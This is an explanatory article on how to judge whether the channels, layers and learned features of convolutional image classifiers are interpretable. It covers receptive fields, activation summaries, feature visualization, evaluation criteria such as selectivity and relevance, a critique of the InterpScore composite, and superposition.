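# How to evaluate whether layers and units of deep image classifiers are interpretable

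## What layers, units and locations are in a convolutional classifier

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for grid-shaped data such as images. When used as a classifier, it takes in the pixel values of a picture, outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, and predicts the category with the highest score. It computes the scores from the pixels through layers of intermediate numbers, often hundreds of thousands of them for a single picture. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what these numbers measure, by adjusting the network's weights (6.8 million of them in GoogLeNet, an older classifier used in much of this research) until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of example photographs. Some of the intermediate numbers track things a person would recognise, such as fur or a wheel, while others don't, or not obviously.

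### One image through a small network

A colour image 32 pixels high and 32 wide is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier that takes this image as input might have 16 filters in its first layer, each a small block of weights, here 3 × 3 × 3. To apply a filter to a patch of the image, the network multiplies each of the 27 weights by the value at the same position in the patch, then adds up the products plus a constant. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. With a border of zeros around the image, the filter fits in 32 × 32 places, and the sums form a 32 × 32 grid called an activation map (or feature map). The output of one filter is a channel, so this layer has 16 channels.

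A filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right detects vertical edges. It outputs a large positive number where the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right, a large negative number where it changes from bright to dark, and zero where brightness is uniform. The network applies the same weights at every location, so the filter responds to an edge the same way wherever it appears.

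Three more steps usually follow. Normalization shifts and rescales each channel to keep its values in a manageable range. The most common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling shrinks the maps. For example, 2 × 2 max pooling keeps the largest value in each block of four, which leaves 16 × 16 × 16 numbers.

The second layer does the same to the output of the first. Its filters measure 3 × 3 × 16, with one slice of weights for each of the first layer's 16 channels, so they combine edges and colour patches instead of raw colours. The layer has 32 of these filters, and after another round of pooling its output is an 8 × 8 × 32 block. The network then averages each of the 32 maps to one number and computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Real classifiers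 stack many more layers, and some have skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one.

The step at which an evaluator reads a channel matters, because the channel's values can be negative before the ReLU but not after it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) takes its units from convolution layers, normalization layers and skip-connection blocks, so "a channel" in that paper can mean the output of any of the three.

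### Cutting up a layer's output

Any convolutional layer outputs a block of numbers arranged by height × width × channels. In the classifier VGG-16, the block for a 224 × 224-pixel image is 7 × 7 × 512 after the last pooling step, or 25,088 numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on GoogLeNet in the online journal Distill, describes the ways to slice such a block and the drawbacks of each.

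A channel is a 7 × 7 grid of numbers showing how strongly one filter responded across the image. Channels are useful for testing whether the network detects, for example, floppy ears, but summarizing the whole grid loses where the ears were. A spatial position is a column of 512 numbers, the layer's full response at one place in the image, which mixes all the concepts present there. A single cell, one channel at one position, avoids both problems, but each layer has tens of thousands of cells, too many to inspect.

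The article's fourth option is to group cells that tend to be active together. This method flattens the block into a table of positions by channels, then uses matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as the product of two small ones, to reduce the whole layer to a handful of groups that are easier to take in. But it fits a new set of groups to each image, so they are of little use for understanding what a layer has learned in general.

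Papers use these terms inconsistently. The Distill articles use "neuron" for a single cell, which holds one number, while *CoSy* (2024), a method for scoring written descriptions of neurons, uses it for a whole channel, which holds a full map. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) defines a unit as an individual neuron, "typically a single channel in a convolutional layer". The broadest useful sense of "unit" is any single number that the network computes from an image, including weighted combinations of channels. A channel is a unit in this sense once its map is reduced to one value. "Location" is used even more loosely, for a layer, a channel or a spatial position.

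### How much of the image a cell depends on

The receptive field of a cell is the region of the input image that can affect its value. In the small network above, a cell in the first activation map depends on 3 × 3 pixels. After pooling, a cell draws on four overlapping patches of that size, which together span 4 × 4. A second-layer filter covers 3 × 3 of those pooled cells, whose fields lie two pixels apart, so it reaches 8 × 8 pixels, and the second pooling extends this to 10 × 10. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

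$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of cells the window moves at each step. Each layer widens the image region that a cell depends on by its window width minus one, multiplied by the product of all earlier strides. Cells deep in a network depend on much more of the image than cells near the start because each layer combines neighbouring cells that already cover a region of the image, and pooling spaces those regions further apart.

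Araujo and colleagues calculate that receptive fields at the last convolutional stage are 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50. The input is usually about 224 pixels wide, so any cell in ResNet-50's final maps can in principle depend on every pixel. In all three networks, the centres of adjacent cells' fields are 32 pixels apart, so the fields overlap heavily.

A cell's value depends mainly on pixels near the centre of its theoretical receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence as the derivative of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. Pixels near the centre reach the cell along many more paths through the layers than pixels at the rim, so influence falls away from the centre roughly as a bell curve. Under simplifying assumptions, they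 showed that the width of this effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers. In a network trained to label every pixel of street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels across, while the effective field was about 100 before training and about 150 after. They also trained a classifier on 32-pixel images with a theoretical field of 74 pixels, and the effective field still did not fill the image. An image cropped to a unit's theoretical receptive field will therefore probably include many pixels that hardly affected the unit.

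### Reducing a map to one number

To rank images by how strongly they drive a channel, an evaluator has to turn its activation map into a single value. The two common choices are the mean over all positions and the maximum:

$$a_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y}, \qquad a_{\max} = \max_{x,y} a_{x,y}$$

The choice can change which images count as top-activating, that is, which images in a dataset drive the unit hardest. Suppose a channel responds to stripes and has a 3 × 3 map. Three invented images might give these values:

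| Image | Activation map, row by row | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait with a small striped tie | 0 0 0 / 0 9 0 / 0 0 0 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Zebra in the upper left | 4 4 0 / 4 4 0 / 0 0 0 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Faintly striped wallpaper | 3 3 3 / 3 3 3 / 3 3 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. A person who sees the images with the highest maximum might well decide that the channel detects ties or men in suits, but is more likely to think of stripes after seeing the images of wallpaper, which have the highest mean.

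Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, describe the maximum as measuring the peak strength of activation and the mean as measuring its amount, and warn that a small, intense spot can dominate the maximum. They suggest recording the standard deviation with the mean to distinguish one strong response from many weak ones. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, say that pictures chosen by the maximum are harder for people to read because the concept may occupy only a small part of each one. Summing over the map, which ranks images just as the mean does, favours pictures that show the concept in several places.

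The mean also fails when a channel holds negative values. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector similar to the one described earlier. Each interior pixel enters the total with positive and negative weights that cancel, so the average over the whole map is close to zero however many edges the image contains. Averaging after a ReLU avoids this. The paper instead applies max pooling and then takes the mean. It rejects using only the centre cell, because the result would depend on that cell's receptive field and couldn't be compared across layers or networks.

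To summarise a channel's activations across positions, Zimmermann and colleagues use the mean, while *Summit* (2019), a tool that maps which channels matter for each class, takes the maximum. One direct comparison suggests that this choice can affect results a lot. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) tested how well a method recovered known relations between objects and their parts when it pooled local features in different ways. The F1 score, which combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links found, was 0.893 for the mean, 0.689 for a softmax-weighted average, which gives exponentially more weight to positions with stronger activations, and 0.36 for the maximum. Almost all the links found with the maximum were correct, but it missed more than three quarters of the true ones. The features came from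 sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations, so the ranking may not hold for plain channels.

### Two kinds of picture

A person can't tell from numbers alone what a channel responds to, so evaluators look at images. The simplest to obtain are the top-activating images. Evaluators run a dataset through the network, reduce the channel's map to one number for each image, and keep the few images with the highest numbers. Zimmermann and colleagues show people nine at a time. These are real photographs of the kind the network handles, but they are of limited use because features in photographs tend to occur together. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the top images for a unit sensitive to feathers would probably all show birds, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak or the blue sky behind.

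Feature visualization tries to get round this by making an image from scratch. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) states the aim as an optimization problem,

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, a_i^l(\theta, x)$$

where $a_i^l$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $l$, $\theta$ stands for the network's fixed weights and $x$ is the image. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats, often for thousands of steps. The target can be a single cell, a whole channel, an entire layer or a class score.

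Without constraints, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a viewer. *Feature Visualization* (2017), another Distill article, surveys ways to reduce this noise, such as slightly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image between steps so that only robust patterns remain. All of them push the image toward what people find natural, and how faithfully the final images represent a unit is disputed.

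A single synthetic image can also show only part of what a unit responds to. In one of the article's examples from GoogLeNet, the image for a channel seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Generating several images together, with a reward for differences between them, produced some that had fur texture but no eyes. Photographs from the dataset broadly fit this pattern, including one of a spoon with fur-like colour and texture. Images for another GoogLeNet channel showed cats, foxes and car bodies. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic.

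### Interpretability and explainability

Pictures like these help show what a channel has learned to respond to, which is a different question from why the network called a particular photograph a boat. *FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) defines the two separately. Model interpretation aims to determine, from a model's internal representations and its training data, which characteristics of the data those representations encode. Model explanation aims to justify the model's output for a single input, in practice by indicating which characteristics of the input the model took into account. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas add that interpretation should in practice reveal which internal features are critical for the model's functioning, which is a stronger requirement than showing that people can recognise them.

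*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text. An explanation is the collection of features in that domain that contributed to a decision on a given example, such as a heatmap of the pixels that most support "boat". The tutorial mostly interprets output classes rather than the network's inner workings, but its definition of interpretation applies equally well to a hidden channel.

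The interpretability of a location in the network is how well a person can understand what it responds to. Its explainability is how well it can be used to say why the network gave a particular output for a particular image. A location can have one without the other. For example, a channel that responds to grass is highly interpretable if everyone who looks at its pictures agrees that it does. But it doesn't explain the "dog" score for a photograph of a dog on a lawn if the score would be the same without it. A score may also depend on a channel whose pictures nobody can describe, in which case citing the channel as the reason for the score is correct but not very helpful.

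Many authors use the two words interchangeably, as Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas complain. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) call feature visualization an "explanation method (or interpretability method)", but their experiment measures how well people can predict a channel's activation, which is interpretability in the sense above. Achtibat and colleagues call both tasks explanation and separate them by scope, using "local" for single predictions and "global" for what the model has learned in general.

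## Deciding what "interpretable" has to mean

Authors use "interpretability" loosely partly because the field has never settled on a definition. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) remark that most earlier work went no further than "you will know it when you see it". They define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a person understands. Ideally, these explanations are if-then rules, or at least the ingredients for them. The terms come from knowledge of the subject, and for images they include colours, textures, object parts and scenes.

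This standard is broad. Zhang and colleagues accept that the Linux source code counts as interpretable under it, although a developer might find the code overwhelming. The verdict also depends on the audience, since a radiologist may recognise a pattern in a lung scan that means nothing to anyone else. Nor does the standard specify what to measure, and Zimmermann and colleagues write that interpretability research has always struggled to agree on measurement scales. To judge a particular channel, an evaluator needs narrower questions that they can answer by measuring something.

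### Seven questions about a unit

Labeling a channel "wheel" implies that it matches a concept people can name. To check this, an evaluator needs images in which people have marked the wheels, and a measure of how well the channel's strong activations coincide with the marks, such as the overlap between the two regions.

A channel that responds reliably to wheels may also respond to many other things, in which case it isn't selective. Suppose a channel is active for 180 of 200 photographs with a wheel and for 2% of 9,800 photographs without one. That 2% is 196 photographs, so more than half of the photographs that activate the channel contain no wheel. Testing selectivity therefore requires a large, varied set of images without wheels, including objects easily mistaken for wheels, such as plates and clock faces.

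A channel can be predictable without having a name. To test predictability, an experimenter shows people some images that activate the channel and asks which of two new images will activate it more. People may succeed without being able to describe the pattern. They may also fail on a correctly labelled channel if the label is too vague to guide the choice.

A channel could pass all these tests and still make no difference to the output. Its relevance can be tested by intervening, for example by setting the channel to zero and recording how the class scores change. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) shows that selectivity does not guarantee relevance. It studied a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and found 36 neurons selective for speckle, a grainy corruption common in radar images. Restoring only those neurons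 did not improve the reconstruction. This result may not carry over to classifiers, which are trained to label images rather than reconstruct them.

A channel is stable if it responds the same way after a harmless change to the image, such as slight noise or a shift of a few pixels. The evaluator first has to decide which changes are harmless, then compares activations before and after. A channel that detects the weave of a fabric, for example, ought to respond less when the image is blurry.

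Coverage is how much of the unit's behaviour the description accounts for. Top-activating images come from the extreme end of a channel's range, and a label such as "wheel" may be right there but wrong for moderate activations. Coverage should therefore be judged by how well the description fits activations across the whole range. The choice of metric matters, because Oikarinen (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common metrics kept the same score after massive changes to the concept labels.

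Many papers call this "completeness", but the word has other uses. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a set of units that stands for a whole layer. Dey and colleagues measured how accuracy changed when they removed neurons from layers of AlexNet and, separately, when they removed principal components (the combinations of neurons that capture the most variation). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, defines a completeness test for explanations of a network's behaviour. For every internal variable that the explanation leaves out, the tester substitutes values drawn from a baseline distribution, then checks whether the behaviour remains. More than one explanation might pass this test.

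Falsifiability applies to the account of what a unit does rather than to the unit itself. The claim "this channel detects wheels" is falsifiable if the evaluator says in advance which images should leave the channel inactive. "This channel helps with vehicles" is hard to falsify because it rules out almost nothing. Evaluators can show that an account is falsifiable by listing, before the test, its predictions and the results that would count against them.

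### InterpScore, an average of four criteria

Bocini's (2025) master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, combines selectivity, causal impact, robustness and human consistency into one number called InterpScore. Bocini tested it on CLIP RN50x4, a mostly convolutional network trained to match images with captions. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of 640 numbers that can be compared with the embedding of a text, rather than assigning it to one of a fixed list of classes. Bocini took channels from the last convolutional block, which has 2,560 of them, and reduced each channel's 9 × 9 map to its maximum.

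Selectivity compares a channel's activations on clean images of a concept $X$ with its activations on other clean images:

$$S = \Phi\!\left(\frac{J\,d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_X - \mu_{\bar X}}{s_p}$$

Here $\mu_X$ and $\mu_{\bar X}$ are the two mean activations, $s_p$ is their pooled standard deviation, $J$ is a small-sample correction close to 1, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A channel that doesn't separate the two sets scores 0.5. If both sets of activations are normally distributed with equal variance, $S$ is the probability that a random image of the concept activates the channel more than a random image from the other set.

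Causal impact is the distance that the embedding $E(x)$ moves, relative to its length, when the experimenter switches the channel off ($E_0$) or doubles it ($E_2$):

$$C = 1 - e^{-c}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\!\left[\frac{\lVert E_0(x) - E(x)\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert} + \frac{\lVert E_2(x) - E(x)\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert}\right]$$

Robustness compares mean activation on altered and clean images of the concept:

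$$R = \frac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(r_{\text{ben}}) + \sigma(r_{\text{adv}})\big], \qquad \sigma(r) = \min(r,\, 1/r)$$

The ratio $r_{\text{ben}}$ is for images with added noise or shuffled pieces, and $r_{\text{adv}}$ is for adversarial images, in which an algorithm has slightly changed the pixels to disturb the network. Altered images count only if people still recognised the concept in them.

Human consistency is the share of images in a set $\mathcal{S}$ that people recognised as showing the concept:

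$$H = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} h_i$$

The value $h_i$ is 1 for a recognised image and 0 otherwise. The set contains images of the concept that activate the channel more strongly than 95% of clean non-concept images do, along with DeepDream feature visualizations of the channel. In all, 110 participants typed what they saw into two text boxes, and close variants of the right word counted as correct.

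InterpScore is the plain average, $(S + C + R + H)/4$. The results for the ten channels were:

| Concept | S | C | R | H | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Raised hand | 0.999 | 0.177 | 0.234 | 0.840 | 0.563 |
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |
| Droplets | 1.000 | 0.157 | 0.313 | 0.634 | 0.526 |
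| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Australia | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.436 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

Selectivity barely varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.00023, compared with about 0.07 for InterpScore. Bocini concludes that InterpScore reveals differences that selectivity alone does not show. Bocini also reports that a version of InterpScore without the human data, $(S + C + R)/3$, explained about 0.20 more of the variance in human recognition than selectivity did.

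The first result is weaker than it looks because Bocini chose all ten channels for their high selectivity, so their scores could hardly differ. The formula also shrinks the remaining differences, since any $d$ above 4 gives a score above 0.997, and the Trump channel's $d$ was 8.36. Selectivity therefore adds 0.25 to every channel's total and has almost no effect on the ranking. The scores would probably have varied much more in a random sample of the 2,560 channels.

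Equal weights don't give the other three criteria equal influence either. In the table, human consistency accounts for about 77% of the variance in InterpScore, robustness for nearly all the rest, and causal impact for less than 1%.

The gain of 0.20 has little support. The rank correlation between the human-free score and human consistency was 0.33, and with ten channels, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time (p = 0.347). The scores in the table don't reproduce the gain, since their ordinary correlation is about −0.07, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance.

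Another problem is that causal impact, $C$, measures the size of a change but not its direction. If switching off the "fire" channel made an image's embedding more similar to the text "fire", the channel would get the same score as if the embedding had become less similar by the same amount. So $C$ shows that the channel affects the output, but not that its label is right.

Selectivity can be close to 1 even when most of the images that activate a channel lack the concept. If activations are bell-shaped, the imaginary wheel channel above would score about 0.99. Human consistency doesn't detect this problem because every natural image in its set shows the concept by design, so a channel's score doesn't drop if it also responds to something unrelated.

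An invented channel labelled "lighthouse" shows what averaging can hide. On 30 lighthouse images its mean activation is 3.0, and on 30 others it is 0.5, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.0, so $S$ is 0.96. Switching it off or doubling it moves the embedding by only 2%, so $C$ is 0.02. Mean activation falls to 2.7 on noisy images and 2.4 on adversarial ones, which makes $R$ 0.85. People recognise a lighthouse in 90% of the images. The total is

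$$\frac{0.96 + 0.02 + 0.85 + 0.90}{4} \approx 0.68$$

This channel would rank above all ten in the thesis, although the network would produce nearly the same output without it. The ranking would badly mislead someone looking for channels that explain the network's output. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion would have exposed the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly requires explanations in general to be faithful to the computation, legible to people and broad enough to hold across examples, and meeting only two of these requirements is not enough. Bocini calls equal weighting a pragmatic default and recommends reporting the four scores next to the composite, which is the more useful way to read the results.

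### Five colour units that passed every test

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) proposed an index of how strongly a neuron responds to a specific colour. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) describes calculating it by converting the 100 image patches that most activate the neuron to greyscale and measuring the change in activation. The change is large if colour matters to the neuron and small if shape is enough to activate it. The index doesn't cover weaker activations or show whether the network uses the neuron.

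*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (ICML 2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an interpretation of a unit to be complete, falsifiable and relevant. The study tested colour units with causal ablation, controlled synthetic stimuli, categorization of natural images, and interventions on the input.

These tests make up for each other's weaknesses. Synthetic stimuli can separate colour from shape, but they don't look like the photographs the network normally handles, so natural images are a necessary check. In natural images, colour is correlated with other features, as green is with leaves. Changing only the colour shows which of the two the unit responds to. Ablation is needed to test whether later layers depend on the unit, because the other tests don't show this.

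Five units met all three criteria. They came from ResNet50, which is convolutional, and from two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32. The units' selectivity was excitatory, inhibitory or bimodal, and they covered different parts of the spectrum. An inhibitory unit activates less when its colour is present, so its top-activating images would mostly lack the colour that best describes it. Someone who looked only at those images would probably not identify that colour.

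The five units are good evidence that researchers can rigorously understand some individual artificial neurons, but they don't show how common such units are. Colour is also an unusually convenient concept to test, because an experimenter can vary hue in small steps and know exactly what has changed. The same protocol would be harder to apply to "wheel" or "dog's snout", which have no such scale.

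### Claims that could turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) call for falsifiability in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition, and that striking pictures make this worse. A vivid image can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully.

Their main example is saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a decision. In one experiment they cite, many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after the experimenters replaced all of the network's weights with random ones. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right even when they had nothing to do with what the network learned. Other studies found that saliency maps gave people little or no help in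 predicting a network's output.

Leavitt and Morcos similarly argue that a picture of what activates a unit encourages viewers to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit handles a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. For example, optimizing an image to activate a unit that responds to random noise may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the unit most.

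They show how to repair a bad claim in stages. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function", which no experiment could refute because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A slightly better version predicts that selective neurons should exist if selectivity is important. This is testable, but such neurons might exist even if selectivity were unimportant, and the claim includes no estimate of how many to expect by chance. A third version predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower test accuracy, which at least concerns cause and effect.

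The strongest version of an interpretability claim predicts where ablation will reduce accuracy and by how much. For example, ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. The claim also includes a rival hypothesis, so that any result can count against at least one of the two. If the network relies more on curve information spread across many neurons, removing that combined direction should reduce accuracy more than ablating single neurons.

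An evaluator can likewise claim, for example, that painting over the wheels in a photograph will cut the wheel channel's activation by at least half, while painting over an equal area elsewhere will hardly change it. If the channel instead detects circles, dinner plates should activate it as much as wheels do.

Falsifiability is only a minimum requirement, since plenty of testable claims about a channel are trivial. Leavitt and Morcos also suggest that researchers should focus on properties spread across many neurons, which goes further than their argument requires. Their evidence mostly concerns whether networks need class-selective units and doesn't settle whether a careful description of one unit can be correct.

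### What each kind of evidence supports

Even a well-designed test can lead to the wrong conclusion if the evaluator infers too much from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws heavily on the history of neuroscience to set out five principles for such inferences. All five rest on the point that results depend on how researchers measure. For example, using a channel's mean instead of its maximum can reverse a ranking of images.

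Finding a selective unit doesn't show that single units are the right level for explaining a network's behaviour. Neuroscientists could still read task information from prefrontal cortex activity after excluding the individually selective neurons. Someone who finds a wheel channel should therefore check whether the rest of the layer also carries information about wheels. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They don't reject single units, and cite interpretable ones whose manipulation changed a network's behaviour.

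Information can be present in a layer without the network using it. Alvarez and Konkle write "representation" for mere encoding and "Representation" for encoding that has a function in the system. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) shows how much a test's conclusion depends on its input. A positive result on activations means that a group of units carries information, missing from the rest of the layer, about how the classes differ, but the network may not use that information. The same test can be run on relevance scores, which estimate how much each unit contributed to an output. A positive result then means that the network uses the group differently for different classes. A negative result shows little in either case, because the test may lack power or other units may carry the same information.

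An intervention can show that a unit matters without showing what it does. Temporarily silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs its singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream. In some language models, by contrast, later components partly compensate for a removed part. The effect of an ablation thus reflects both the unit and how the rest of the network reacts. To find out what the unit does, a researcher has to state what operation it supposedly performs and predict which later quantities will change and which won't.

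We can know what several units do without knowing how they depend on each other. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one hemisphere's motor cortex recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced that side. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time. Evidently, each side could restore the other. Similarly, removing either of two redundant channels in a classifier could have no effect, while removing both could have a large effect.

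The last principle is to check what stays the same across conditions, such as repeated training runs, and to reconsider the choice of unit if necessary. Hu and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders in which individual features changed from run to run, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. An explanation of one feature might therefore apply only to a single run.

The paper makes an argument and offers no new experiments or pass/fail thresholds. It is useful for matching the strength of a claim to the evidence. Most of these steps are unnecessary for describing what a channel responds to, but they are needed to support a claim to have found a mechanism.

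### Matching the criteria to the purpose

Which of the seven questions matter depends on the evaluator's aim. The aim of comparing whole networks may get more attention. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that computer vision researchers have put nearly all their effort into building and comparing methods, and little into finding out how interpretable the models are. The table shows one reasonable way to match questions to aims. Falsifiability is necessary in every case, so the table lists it only where it needs special care.

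| Purpose | Questions that matter most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing a layer for ideas | Match, predictability | The labels are starting points for later tests |
| Using a channel to find images of a concept | Match, selectivity, stability | False alarms and missed images are the main costs |
| Explaining one prediction | Match or predictability, selectivity, relevance | The cited channel must be understandable and must have affected this output |
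| Removing a channel to correct a bias | Selectivity, relevance, coverage | Anything else the channel responds to may cause side effects |
| Comparing layers or networks | Predictability or match, on randomly chosen units | Hand-picked units can't represent a layer |
| Claiming to understand a unit | All seven | The evaluator should name rival accounts and the results that would favour them |

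## Choosing channels, directions or learned features as the units

For any of these purposes, the evaluator first has to decide what to count as a unit. The obvious choice is the channel, since the network computes channels anyway. But an evaluator can also read a layer through weighted combinations of its channels. In a layer of $N$ channels with activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$, any list of weights $u_1, \dots, u_N$ defines a new unit:

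$$a_u(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} u_k \, a_k(x)$$

A layer's activation space has one axis for each channel, and a set of weights, one per channel, specifies a direction in it. A single channel is the direction with one weight equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. A basis is the set of directions someone uses to analyze the layer. Researchers use the word loosely, often including sets with more directions than channels.

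A layer can look easy to interpret in one basis and hard to interpret in another, even though it contains the same information in both. A statement such as "40% of this layer's units are interpretable" therefore means little unless we know the basis.

### Three features in two channels

The main reason to look beyond channels is that many of them are polysemantic, like the GoogLeNet channel that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) motivate this hypothesis in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* by arguing that natural images generally contain more interpretable features than a network has neurons.

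Imagine a layer with two channels that has to represent wheels, fur and grass:

| Image contains | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 | 0.7 × (channel 1 + channel 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Grass | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Wheel and fur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

Channel 1 responds to wheels and grass, and channel 2 to fur and grass, so both are polysemantic. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives a unit that, in the first three rows, is positive only for wheels. The weighted sum in the last column exceeds 0.9 for grass but not for a wheel or fur alone. Two channels can therefore represent three features, and combinations of the channels separate those features better than the individual channels do.

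The scheme fails in the last row, where an image with both a wheel and fur produces the same activations as an unusually strong patch of grass, and the wheel unit reads zero. Superposition works only if the features rarely occur together.

The last row adds up the patterns for wheel and fur, which is what the word "superposition" originally meant. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) quotes the definition that Smolensky gave in 1990, where $\Psi$ is the representation and the $p_i$ are properties that hold at the same time:

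$$\Psi\Big(\bigwedge_i p_i\Big) = \sum_i \Psi(p_i)$$

This definition says nothing about how many features there are. The newer hypothesis adds that they outnumber the channels.

Channels can be polysemantic without superposition. If wheels produced the activations (1, 0.5) and fur produced (0.5, 1), both channels would respond to both features, even though there are as many channels as features. A distributed code, which spreads a concept over several neurons, can also be easy to read. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how neural networks work internally, describes compositional codes, which represent an object through several independent features. For example, a network could represent a red ball with one channel for red and another for round. Both channels are easy to understand, although neither represents a red ball by itself.

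### Rotating a layer at random

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. They looked at the images that most activated each, and both sets seemed coherent. If they were right, there would be no reason to prefer channels over any other direction.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested this on conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, in a network trained to recognise places. They multiplied the layer's 256 channels by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, and the next layer can undo it exactly. If $f$ is the network up to conv5 and $g$ is the rest, then

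$$g(f(x)) = g\big(Q^{\top} Q f(x)\big)$$

The rotated layer thus contains everything the original did. Zhou and colleagues then counted unique detectors, the different labelled concepts that at least one unit matched, and found 80% fewer in the rotated layer than in the original. The count fell steadily as the rotation increased toward the full one. Ten more full rotations also lowered the count in two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on a larger set of places and the other on the objects in ImageNet.

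To check that a network could learn from the rotated activations, the researchers took an AlexNet trained on the larger set of places, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining. It reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

The channels of a trained AlexNet therefore match human concepts much more often than arbitrary directions do. The experiment also shows that a network's accuracy does not indicate whether people can understand its units, since two networks can classify equally well even when one has five times as many unique detectors in a layer.

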